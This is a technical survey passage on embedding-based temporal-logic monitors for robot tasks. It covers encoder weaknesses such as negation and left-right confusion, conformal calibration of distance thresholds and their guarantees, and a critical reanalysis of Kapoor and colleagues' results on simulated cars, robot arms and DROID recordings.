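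Negation is a problem only when the target is a text. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that CLIP-style models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. In a multiple-choice test, CLIP picked the right answer 82% of the time when that answer described what was in the image, and 3% of the time when it described what was absent. Larger models and the newer SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better overall. One likely reason is that negation is rare in training data, occurring in at most 0.7% of captions according to figures cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

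ETL can avoid this by using the text "the gripper is holding a cup" as the target and putting the negation in the formula.

### Better reference images, crops and patches

The easiest remedy is to take the minimum distance over more reference images, which should vary in camera distance as well as in lighting and the cup's position. Kapoor and colleagues do not report how accuracy changes with the number of reference images, but image search offers indirect evidence. Meivar and colleagues searched a collection of 100 million images using several sizes of each query image and, without any new training, obtained the best published results for a search without a second ranking step. More reference images cannot solve the problem in the lamp example if the gripper looks nearly the same with and without the cup.

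Cropping addresses that problem directly by making the object a larger part of the image. In the same search task, cropping the candidate images with an object detector before a second comparison raised the score from 29.2 to 42.0 out of 100. However, a monitor that relies on a detector will miss objects that the detector misses. When the relevant place is known in advance, a fixed crop around the tray avoids the need for a detector, and a camera on the robot's wrist similarly provides a close view of the gripper. Another option is to keep the whole image and draw red boxes around detected objects. Chew and colleagues found that this raised accuracy away from the centre by 40 points for one model but lowered it by 10 for another, so it needs testing with the encoder in use.

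A monitor can also compare patches and skip the pooling. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) describes a method that first separates an object from its background, then finds the best match for each of its patches in the other image and averages the similarities. To keep track of position, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou multiply each patch embedding by its horizontal coordinate, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and average the results. Suppose three patches match the word "cup" with strengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from left to right, and "plate" with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The weighted averages are

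$$\frac{-0.8+0+0.1}{3}\approx-0.23 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-0.1+0+0.8}{3}\approx 0.23$$

The cup's value is lower, so the cup is on the left. Comparing values this way raised accuracy on left and right from 51–53% to 81–96% in a collection of 118,287 images, without any training. The method gives each named object a single location, so it cannot handle two cups.

The choice of encoder matters even when patch-level features are used. *Readout Blindness* (2026) used these features to locate objects in 412 photographs, then checked the objects' relative positions. The result contradicted the correct answer in 147 photographs with CLIP and in 36 with SigLIP 2. For the 12 photographs of cups, the counts were 6 with CLIP and 0 with SigLIP 2.

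### Text targets

Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested text targets by using OpenCLIP to compare two descriptions with 16 images from a simulated house. "Fireplace and coffee table" matched images 0 to 7 better, and "hardwood floors and white walls" matched images 8 to 15 better, as they should. They tested only large features of a room and did not set a threshold.

A text description is useful for specifying a situation nobody has photographed, such as a fire in this kitchen. It is a poor choice for spatial relations such as "the cup is left of the plate", where the caption tests gave results near chance. Distances between text and images are generally on a different scale from distances between images, so a text predicate needs its own threshold.

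### Adapting the encoder and adding history

Further training can make an encoder more sensitive to relevant differences or less sensitive to irrelevant ones. Meivar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 to tolerate changes in how much of the image an object fills. This matched the gain from using several sizes of the query, while encoding each image only once. For recordings of real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues chose a VAE from a video model trained on the same collection of recordings. They write that it separates situations better than general encoders such as DINOv2, but give no figures.

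Adaptation does not always work. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch with varying numbers of captions about spatial relations. Accuracy on left and right stayed at about 50%, even when every caption stated a relation. Training on negated captions has given mixed results. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues searched for images with simple negated queries. The original CLIP returned a correct first result for 44.9% of these queries, one fine-tuned model for 53.1%, and another for 30.7%. The team reached 54.3% without retraining CLIP by finding a direction in the text encoder that separates negated captions from ordinary ones and shifting the negated queries along it.

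For a simulated car, Kapoor and colleagues used an encoder from a Dreamer-based world model that keeps a history of earlier observations. Such an encoder can help distinguish an open gripper before a grasp from one after a release, which look the same. The drawback for ETL is that if the embedding reflects the route as well as the current view, two runs that reach the same goal by different routes may have different embeddings there. The engineer would then need target embeddings from several complete runs, because a single photograph doesn't show the route.

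### When the policy and the monitor share an encoder

Using the policy's own encoder for the monitor saves computation, since the robot encodes each image only once. But an image that causes the policy to make an error may then also cause the monitor to miss it. Suppose the cup has slipped out of the gripper, but a reflection on the fingers gives the image nearly the same embedding as one of the gripper holding a cup. Because of that embedding, the policy continues towards the tray and the monitor's "holding" predicate stays true, so the monitor raises no alarm.

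Embedding errors that affect both the policy and the monitor can greatly increase the rate of undetected failures. If the policy fails in 2% of runs and the monitor independently misses 10% of those failures, 0.2% of runs fail without an alarm. If every failure instead comes from an embedding error that also makes the monitor miss the failure, the figure is 2%. Neither ETL paper measures how often such shared errors occur.

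A planner that optimises an ETL formula makes the problem worse because it searches for actions whose predicted embeddings score well. If the embeddings of some images are close to the target for the wrong reason, the planner may steer towards those images, and a monitor with the same encoder, targets and distance function will report success when the robot arrives.

Giving the monitor a different encoder from the policy's helps only if the two make different mistakes. The left-right failure affected all ten encoders in one study, and the weakness away from the centre affected all 17 models in another. A different kind of sensor is more independent. For "the gripper is holding the cup", the monitor could also check the force on the fingers, which a reflection does not affect. With any combination, the engineer should report the monitor's miss rate separately for runs in which the policy failed.

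## Setting the distance threshold and what its guarantee covers

An embedding distance of 0.4 has no physical meaning. It may separate two nearly identical views of a cup on a tray with one encoder, and a cup on the tray from a cup on the floor with another. Someone has to label recorded frames to find out what distances occur when the predicate is true and when it is false. The threshold of 0.409 in the grasp example is specific to one encoder, one distance function and one set of reference images, and has to be set again if any of these changes.

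Detector confidences have a similar problem, although they always lie between 0 and 1. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two detectors on 4,306 images and raised an alarm if any box reached a chosen confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. To miss no more than 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

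### The F1-optimal threshold

Kapoor and colleagues propose two ways to set the threshold $\epsilon$ for an ETL predicate. Both use calibration runs with a true-or-false label for every frame. A *true frame* is one in which the predicate really holds, and the monitor *accepts* a frame if its distance to the target is at most $\epsilon$.

The first method chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score:

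$$F1(\epsilon)=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true frames that the monitor accepts, $FP$ the number of false frames it accepts, and $FN$ the number of true frames it misses. A program tries every distance in the calibration data as the threshold and keeps the best one. With six frames, the search looks like this:

| Distance, tried as threshold | Cup on the tray? | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
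|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | yes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.28 | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | yes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.36 | no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.41 | yes | 4 | 1 | 0 | **0.89** |
| 0.45 | no | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |

The best threshold here is 0.41, but it depends on how long the robot spends in each situation. If the arm moved more slowly on its way to the tray, so that each false frame appeared three times, the F1 score at 0.41 would fall to 0.73, while the score at 0.33 would stay at 0.86. The best threshold would then be 0.33, even though the images would look the same.

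F1 also weights missed frames and false positives equally, which is wrong if the predicate is "near a person". It measures performance only on the calibration data, so it provides no guarantee for new runs.

### The conformal threshold

The second method applies split conformal prediction to whole runs. Each of the $n$ calibration runs gets one score, the largest distance to the target among its true frames. Any lower threshold would miss at least one of those frames. The threshold $\epsilon_{CP}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with the usual rank $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ for an error rate $\alpha$.

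Kapoor and colleagues prove that if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then

$$P\big(\text{every true frame of the new run has distance at most } \epsilon_{CP}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The new run is also scored by the largest distance among its true frames. By the usual ranking argument, this score is at most $\epsilon_{CP}$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it is, the distance for every true frame in the run is within the threshold.

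With $\alpha=0.1$ and forty runs, as in the team's experiment with a simulated car, the threshold is the 37th smallest score. With ten runs, as in its test on recordings of real robot arms, the threshold is the largest score. With fewer than nine runs, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite threshold has the guarantee, and the monitor would have to accept every frame.

A better ranking rule cannot avoid this problem. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, study warning systems that may miss at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of dangerous situations. They prove that if such a system ranks a new case against $T$ dangerous examples, its guaranteed false alarm rate cannot be lower than $1-(T+1)\varepsilon$. With four examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this minimum is 50%.

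Each calibration run must contain at least one true frame. Suppose the engineer keeps all forty runs, but the cup never reaches the tray in twenty of them. Those twenty have no true frame to miss, so they get the lowest possible score. The 37th smallest of the forty scores is therefore the 17th smallest of the twenty real scores, which gives a guarantee of 17/21, or 81%, for runs where the cup does reach the tray. Leaving out the empty runs restores the 90%.

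The reference images must come from runs not used for calibration. A frame has distance zero to itself, so a calibration run that supplied a reference image would have unusually small distances. The published theorem uses a single target, but the same proof works for the minimum distance to several targets.

### What the 90% means

The guarantee covers whole runs, so it is stronger than one for individual frames. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ranking rule to decide when a robot's view is too similar to an image of something it must avoid. It calibrates on pairs of embeddings that a user considers similar, so its 90% guarantee applies to one new pair. If a hazard is visible for 20 frames and each frame independently has a 10% chance of a miss, the monitor detects the hazard in all 20 frames in only about 12% of runs. However, the *AnySafe* threshold also works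 for a new hazard image if its pairs resemble the calibration pairs, whereas an ETL threshold applies to only one predicate.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may do worse. With ten runs, the threshold is the largest of ten scores. The probability that all ten runs come from the easiest 80% of cases is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If they do, the monitor will miss a true frame in more than 20% of new runs. To be 95% sure that the monitor misses a true frame in at most 10% of new runs, the engineer can use the largest score from 29 independent runs, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee may reassure one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a fleet whose warning systems might all fail together.

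The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of runs, so the detection rate can be lower for some kinds. When Sandireddy set a threshold to detect 95% of images with fire or smoke, the two detectors found more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. An engineer can calibrate separately for each kind of object, such as mugs and glasses, but at $\alpha=0.1$ each kind needs at least nine runs.

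Finally, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. In some recordings of real arms, Kapoor and colleagues labelled the gripper as holding an object whenever its sensor reading was above 0.5. For those recordings, the guarantee covers detection of frames with readings above 0.5, which are not quite the same as frames with an object in the gripper.

### When a loose threshold hides a failure

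The theorem limits missed true frames but not false positives. A threshold that accepts every image satisfies it perfectly.

The number of false positives depends on the hardest true frames. When Sandireddy lowered the permitted miss rate from 5% to 1%, false alarms rose from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, because the detectors found nothing in some images of fire or smoke. An ETL threshold is even more sensitive, since one odd frame determines a run's score. If the gripper briefly hides the cup, the distance in that frame may be large enough to raise the threshold for every later run. The engineer can leave frames where the cup is hidden out of the calibration, but the guarantee then no longer covers them.

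Whether false positives are dangerous depends on the formula. For "never near the obstacle", the monitor misses a violation if it fails to detect a frame in which the robot is near. The conformal threshold protects against this error, and a false positive only causes a false alarm. For "eventually placed on the tray", a false positive makes a failed run look successful, and for "always still held", it makes the monitor miss a drop.

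| Formula | Error that can hide a violation | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,\neg\textit{near}$ | missing a true frame | loose |
| $F\,\textit{onTray}$ | accepting a false frame | strict |
| $G\,\textit{held}$ | accepting a false frame | strict |
| $\textit{held}\;U\;\textit{onTray}$ | accepting a false frame, for either predicate | strict for both |

In general, whether a predicate needs a strict or loose threshold depends on how many negations apply to it. The threshold must be strict if the number is even, because making the predicate true more often can then only help satisfy the formula, and loose if the number is odd. An implication counts as a negation of its left-hand side, so in $G(\textit{held}\Rightarrow(\textit{held}\;U\;\textit{onTray}))$ the first *held* needs a loose threshold and the second a strict one. If the distance in a frame falls between the two thresholds,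 the cup counts as held on the left but not on the right, which raises an alarm unless the cup appears to be on the tray.

Suppose an engineer has nine successful runs and nine failed ones for "the cup is on the tray". The successful runs have these scores:

0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.44

With $\alpha=0.1$, the conformal threshold is the largest, 0.44. In each failed run the cup never reaches the tray, so every frame is false. The smallest distances in these runs are:

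0.29, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.58

With a threshold of 0.44, a monitor for "eventually on the tray" reports success in four of the nine failed runs.

### A strict threshold from false frames

The strict threshold comes from reversing the calibration. Each run's score is the smallest distance among its false frames, and the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ now rounded down. The monitor accepts a new frame only if its distance is *less than* this threshold. A new run's score falls below the threshold with probability at most $k/(n+1)\le\alpha$, so the monitor rejects every false frame of that run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Sandireddy uses the same rank for fire alarms, where a low confidence is the dangerous case.

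In the example, $k$ is 1, so the strict threshold is 0.29. The threshold would be the fourth smallest score if there were forty runs. With fewer than nine runs, $k$ is zero and the monitor cannot accept any frame.

The engineer can calibrate the threshold for "eventually on the tray" on failed runs alone, because a false detection makes the verdict wrong only if the cup never arrives. Successful runs can cause a problem in calibration because the last frame before the cup touches the tray looks almost the same as the first frame after. If the earlier frame is included as an example of a cup not on the tray, the threshold may be too strict to recognise a cup on the tray at all. With calibration on failed runs, the monitor is guaranteed to wrongly report success in at most 10% of failed runs.

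For "always still held", the monitor detects the violation if it rejects at least one frame after a drop. The engineer can therefore score each run with a drop by the *largest* distance among its false frames, and again use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold. This gives a higher threshold and fewer false alarms, but the alarm may not come until the cup is on the floor. To get an alarm in the first frame after a drop, the engineer has to use the distance in that frame as the score.

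Failed runs are harder to collect than successful ones, but few are needed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system that uses 25 unsafe runs. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. Adding safe runs reduced false alarms without weakening this guarantee.

An engineer can also keep both thresholds. In the example, a frame below 0.29 counts as true, one above 0.44 as false, and one in between as unknown. If the encoder separates the two situations well, the strict threshold is higher than the loose one. Any value from the loose threshold up to, but not including, the strict one then satisfies both guarantees.

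### Formulas with several predicates

If both predicates in *held* $U$ *onTray* have strict thresholds with $\alpha=0.1$, their error rates add up to 20% in the worst case. By a union bound, setting $\alpha=0.05$ for each predicate keeps the total at most 10%, which requires at least 19 calibration runs per predicate. For the same limit, four predicates would need $\alpha=0.025$ and at least 39 runs each.

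Hoxha and colleagues avoid this for physical quantities by calibrating the largest error over all predicates, and the same idea works for embedding distances. The engineer first uses other runs to choose a provisional threshold $\epsilon_j$ for each predicate $j$ and a scale $\sigma_j$ for how much its distances typically vary. In each calibration run, a program computes how far each threshold would have to move to prevent the dangerous error, upwards if the threshold should be loose and downwards if it should be strict. It divides each movement by $\sigma_j$ and takes the largest result as the run's score. The conformal rule turns these scores into one number $C$, and the final thresholds are $\epsilon_j+C\sigma_j$ for loose predicates and $\epsilon_j-C\sigma_j$ for strict ones. At $\alpha=0.1$, nine runs are enough for any number of predicates, although one badly separated predicate can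 move all the thresholds far.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability. If a new camera added 0.10 to every distance in the example, the loose threshold of 0.44, which covered all nine successful runs, would miss a true frame in two of them. The strict threshold of 0.29 would still reject the false frames, but it would recognise fewer successes. If distances became smaller instead, as a fogged lens might cause by making all images look alike, the loose threshold would still cover the successful runs, but the strict threshold could accept false frames.

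Demonstrations are a less obvious source of shift. The theorem of Kapoor and colleagues assumes that both the calibration runs and the new run are demonstrations. If people guided the arm in the calibration runs and a learned policy controls it afterwards, the guarantee does not apply to the policy. For example, the policy may put the cup down at the edge of the tray, where no demonstrator put it. Demonstrations also contain few failures, so they provide little data for setting a strict threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes calibration on the policy's own runs instead, which is the better choice if the robot can make those runs safely.

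The simplest remedy for a lasting change is to recalibrate. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because the method needs few examples, about 50 unsafe situations in most of their experiments.

If new labelled runs are not available, the engineer can apply Zhao and colleagues' correction, provided that no event's probability has changed by more than $s$. The rank for the loose threshold then becomes $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha+s)\rceil$. With forty runs, $\alpha=0.1$ and $s=0.05$, the threshold is the 39th smallest score instead of the 37th. With only ten runs, the rank is 11, so there is no longer a finite threshold. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends this approach to formulas about space as well as time.

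The limit $s$ needs to hold only for the scores, so it can be small even if a new tablecloth changes nearly every image, provided the distances to the target hardly change. Measuring how much those distances change requires labelled runs with the new tablecloth, and nine such runs would be enough to calibrate from scratch.

With fewer than nine new runs, an engineer can combine them with old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each calibration run a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and replaces the ordinary ranking with a weighted one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the resulting guarantee as

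$$P(\text{no error})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\,d_i,\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the most that the probability of any event can change if run $i$ and the new run swap places. Suppose there are five new runs with $d_i=0$ and forty old ones with $d_i=0.2$. If all have weight 1, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 73%. If the old runs have weight 0.25, it is 77.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends higher weights for recent data for this reason. The actual values of $d_i$ are rarely available, so the formula is more useful for choosing sensible weights than for certifying a robot.

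### Thresholds that adapt during use

Kapoor and colleagues leave adaptive thresholds to future work, but existing methods could supply them. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), needs no limit on the shift. Applied to whole runs, it changes the error rate used for calibration after each one:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

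Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the monitor missed a true frame in run $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a run with a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which loosens the threshold, and a run without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005. Nine runs without a miss therefore offset one run with a miss, and the long-run share of runs with a miss approaches 10%, whatever the data.

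However, this guarantee covers only the long-run average. A monitor that accepted every frame in nine runs and no frame in the tenth would also satisfy it. In practice, the monitor can also accept every frame for a short time. If the first two runs both contain a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Forty calibration scores are too few to give a finite threshold at that rate, so the monitor accepts every frame for the next three runs. If the requirement is "never near the obstacle", it raises constant alarms during those runs.

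A smaller step avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly. Under the update rule, at most 13 of the first 100 runs can contain a miss if $\gamma=0.05$, but up to 31 can if $\gamma=0.005$. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes methods that update the threshold directly. With suitably shrinking steps, these methods keep the long-run guarantee, and the threshold settles if the data stop changing.

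Later work tries to shorten the period of poor performance after a change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift, but these bounds limit the error rate only if that rate varies smoothly with $\alpha_t$. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects earlier results when new data arrive, but its coverage theorem applies only in the long run.

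All these adaptive methods need feedback on the monitor's errors. After each run, someone has to check whether the monitor missed a frame where the ETL predicate was true or, for a strict threshold, whether it accepted a frame where the predicate was false. In a laboratory, a motion-tracking system can provide the labels for this check. In a kitchen, a person would have to review the video, and if an alarm stopped the robot, the video does not show what would have happened without the alarm.

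## How well embedding monitors agree with the true state

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL on a simulated car, simulated robot arms and recordings of real arms. In each test they compared the embedding predicates with ground truth from the simulator, the gripper's sensor or a person's annotation. *Precision* is the share of frames the monitor accepted that were true, *recall* is the share of true frames that it accepted, and F1 combines the two. *Agreement* is the share of all frames in which the monitor matches the ground truth.

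High scores on these measures can be easy to reach. If the cup is on the tray in 5% of frames, a monitor that never accepts a frame has 95% agreement. If the cup is there in 90% of frames, a monitor that accepts every frame has an F1 of 0.95. It therefore matters what share of frames is true. The paper does not list this share, $p$, but one can calculate it from the precision $P$, the recall $R$ and the agreement:

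$$p=\frac{1-\text{agreement}}{(1-R)+R\,(1/P-1)}$$

The share of true frames, $p$, equals the share of frames with an error divided by the number of errors per true frame. Errors include both missed frames and wrongly accepted ones. A monitor that accepts every frame has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is a useful minimum for comparison.

### A simulated car

The car drives at 1 m/s and produces 20 images per second. A conventional feedback controller steers it, so this experiment does not involve a learned policy. Goal A is a circle of radius 0.25 m in the top right corner, goal B is a circle in the top left, and C is a zone of radius 0.5 m around an obstacle in the bottom right. The team recorded 100 runs, set the thresholds on 40 and tested on the other 60. With the F1-optimal threshold, the results were:

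| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| Near C | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 96.5% |
| At A and not near C | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| A, then B (whole runs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The agreement rates overstate how well the monitors work. By the formula above, the car was at A in about 5% of frames and near C in about 7%, so a monitor that never accepted a frame would have agreed with the true state in roughly 95% and 93% of frames. The F1 scores are better evidence. Accepting every frame would give an F1 of only about 0.09 for A and 0.14 for C, so the monitors' higher scores show that the distances contain information about where the car is.

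The row for "at A and not near C" adds no new information. The centres of the two zones are 1.6 m apart, so a car at A is never near C, and the combined condition is true in exactly the same frames as "at A".

The paper presents the first three rows as tests of the formulas "eventually A", "always not C" and their combination, but the numbers appear to be for the predicates inside them. The verdict on "eventually A" stays positive once the car has arrived, so it would be positive in far more than 5% of frames. The distinction matters because a single wrong frame can decide the verdict on a formula, as it can with a detector. The paper does not report how many of the 60 runs had correct verdicts on these formulas.

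The team scored the monitor on whole runs for the sequence "A, then B", and it was right every time. This result means less if few runs visited the goals in another order or missed one, and the paper does not report how many did.

### Simulated robot arms

The next tests have more complicated images, with objects that touch each other and objects that are irrelevant to the task. In *stacking*, an arm has to arrange coloured blocks in a target region. In *sorting*, it pushes two blocks into boxes of the matching colour. Both come from D3IL, a benchmark for learning from demonstrations. The third task, from the MetaWorld benchmark, is to pick up an object and place it beyond a wall.

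The team compared ETL with two monitors that have no written specification. PCA-kmeans measures how far an embedding is from clusters of embeddings from successful runs, and logpZO estimates how unusual an embedding is. The table shows F1 scores. Except in the last column, each method uses the threshold that maximises F1.

| Task | ETL | logpZO | PCA-kmeans | ETL, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
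| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.887 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 | 0.923 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 | 0.789 |

ETL has the highest mean, but it leads logpZO by only 0.027, and that lead disappears with the conformal threshold. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated experiments, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The result is still respectable for ETL because its predicates can be combined into formulas, while the other two methods only report that something looks unusual.

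All the methods did badly on the sorting task. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar situations in this task change the embeddings in less distinctive ways. An F1 of 0.593 may be no better than a constant answer, because a monitor that always answered positive would have scored higher if more than 42% of the cases were positive.

For the pick-and-place task, the team also tested the predicates "grasped" and "placed" separately. "Grasped" had a precision of 0.971, a recall of 0.999, an F1 score of 0.985 and an agreement of 97.3%. "Placed" had a precision of 0.901, a recall of 1.000, an F1 score of 0.948 and an agreement of 91.4%. Both F1 scores are well above those for the car, but both conditions must have been true most of the time. The formula implies that "grasped" was true in about 88% of frames and "placed" in about 78%, perhaps because the recordings continue after the arm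 has finished. Accepting every frame would therefore have given F1 scores of about 0.93 and 0.88. Both predicates score higher than that, but by a much smaller margin than the car predicates do over the same baseline.

The monitor also found the order "grasp, then place" in all 24 test runs. An arm has to grasp an object before it can place it, so the right answer was probably the same in every run. If so, a program that always printed "grasp, then place" would have scored just as well. Even with a fair mixture of cases, 24 correct answers would leave room for error, because a monitor that is right in 88% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting 24 right in a row.

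### What conformal calibration changed

Kapoor and colleagues describe the conformal threshold as a way to miss fewer true frames at the cost of more false ones. They used an error rate of $\alpha=0.1$. For the four predicates with full results, precision and recall changed as follows:

| Predicate | Precision, F1-optimal | Precision, conformal | Recall, F1-optimal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
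| Car at A | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Car near C | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Grasped | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.883 |
| Placed | 0.901 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.916 |

Only the first predicate behaved as described. The car was at A in about 48 of every 1,000 frames. With the F1-optimal threshold, the monitor accepted 40 of these frames and 6 in which the car was not at A. With the conformal threshold, it accepted 45 correct frames and 12 incorrect ones. Precision therefore fell from 0.87 to 0.79, although Kapoor and colleagues write on their project page that recall improved "while maintaining precision".

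Recall fell for the other three predicates. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the monitor to miss true frames in up to 10% of runs. The F1-optimal threshold is not chosen to meet this limit, and it can be looser than the conformal threshold if most frames are true, or if few false frames have distances just above those of the true frames.

For the car, both changes go in the wrong direction. "Eventually at A" needs a strict threshold, but the conformal threshold doubled the number of false frames. "Never near C" needs a loose threshold, but the share of true frames detected fell from 0.94 to 0.92. That drop is small and may be chance, but conformal calibration did not make detection of the obstacle, the only hazard in the experiment, any safer.

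A simple remedy for predicates that need a loose threshold is to calculate both thresholds and use the larger one. Raising a threshold can only make the monitor accept more frames, so the conformal guarantee still holds. This would have kept recall at 0.999 for "grasped" and 1.000 for "placed".

These numbers don't test the guarantee, which concerns whole runs. A recall of 0.92 could mean that the monitor missed a few frames in every run, which would break the 90% guarantee, or that it missed all the true frames in 8% of runs, which would satisfy it. For "grasped", the monitor missed 11.7% of the true frames. If the 24 runs had about equally many true frames, at least three runs contained a miss. Three could occur by chance under a 90% guarantee, but the actual number could be much higher. The team could settle this by counting the test runs with no missed true frames.

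### Five recordings of real arms

The recordings come from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations with real robot arms in many places. The team chose five episodes with two to four phases each and defined a predicate for every phase. They compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, which judged from an image and a description of the desired behaviour whether the robot had completed the task.

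| Task | Phases | ETL: F1 | ETL: agreement | ETL: order | Qwen: F1 | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object → paper | 2 | 0.968 | 0.977 | right | 0.493 | 0.383 | right |
| Tap → spoon | 2 | 0.839 | 0.937 | wrong | 0.292 | 0.700 | right |
| Four-way chain | 4 | 0.531 | 0.862 | right | 0.585 | 0.811 | wrong |
| White → blue cloth | 3 | 0.884 | 0.959 | right | 0.335 | 0.258 | wrong |
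| Bottles → stove | 3 | 0.844 | 0.966 | right | 0.244 | 0.685 | wrong |
| Mean or total | | 0.813 | 0.940 | 4 of 5 | 0.390 | 0.567 | 2 of 5 |

ETL's F1 score is higher than Qwen's by about 0.5 or more on four of the five tasks, which is a large difference even for so few episodes. Qwen scored slightly higher on the longest task, the four-way chain.

The scores for order are much weaker evidence. The two systems differed on four episodes, with ETL right on three and Qwen right on one. If both were equally good, ETL would be right on at least three of four such episodes 5 times in 16. Getting the order right also had little to do with getting the frames right. ETL found the correct order in the four-way chain, where its F1 was 0.531, but not in "tap → spoon", where its F1 was 0.839 and the team found the embeddings of different phases hard to separate.

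The comparison with Qwen was also uneven, because ETL's thresholds were set using labelled frames while Qwen's answers were used without adjustment. On the cloth task, Qwen agreed with the ground truth in only 25.8% of frames, so reversing every answer would have been right about three quarters of the time. Random guessing would not usually be wrong this often. Qwen probably answered "yes" far too often, or answered a slightly different question, since a completed task stays completed after the phase has ended. A few labelled frames could have corrected some of these errors, for example by setting a threshold on the probability of "yes".

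Qwen2-VL-2B is also a small model from 2024, although the paper calls it state-of-the-art. A newer model would probably do better, but perhaps not well enough. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a monitor that predicts the risk of a robot's actions, notes that vision-language models still struggle with small visual differences between successful and failed runs. Designers can also give such a model an easier task than judging single frames. The Sentinel monitor (Agia, 2024) uses a vision-language model only for less time-sensitive failures and detects the rest by checking the consistency of the robot's actions. Together, the two parts detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

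Each task appears in only one episode, and the paper does not state whether the reference images and thresholds came from that episode. If they did, the monitor only had to match frames to others from the same video, with the same camera, table and lighting, which is much easier than recognising a grasp in a new kitchen.

The encoder may also have had an advantage. It belongs to a video model that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, trained on all of DROID's roughly 95,000 recordings, presumably including the test episodes. They describe training the network that predicts future frames, starting from a general video model, but it is unclear whether this changed the encoder. If it did, the results may not carry over to a robot whose recordings were not in the training data. Otherwise, the encoder is less specialised for DROID than Kapoor and colleagues suggest.

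### The predicate that accepted almost every frame

A separate test on DROID gives a better idea of how ETL performs on new recordings, because the calibration and test episodes were definitely different. The team selected 25 episodes in which an arm grasps an object and later releases it, then used ten for calibration and the other fifteen for testing. The images came from the camera on the arm's wrist.

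| Predicate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 0.721 | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.701 |
| Released | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.163 |

(The F1 scores are lower than the precision and recall imply, probably because the team averaged each measure over the episodes.)

The monitor for "released" did not work, because it accepted practically every frame. Its recall was 1.000, so it accepted every frame in which the predicate was true, about 16.2% of the total. It also accepted false frames that made up another 83.7%, which brings the share accepted to 99.9%. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between an open gripper before a grasp and one after a release. But the monitor also accepted nearly all the frames in which the gripper was closed around an object, so the more direct cause is a threshold loose enough to include everything.

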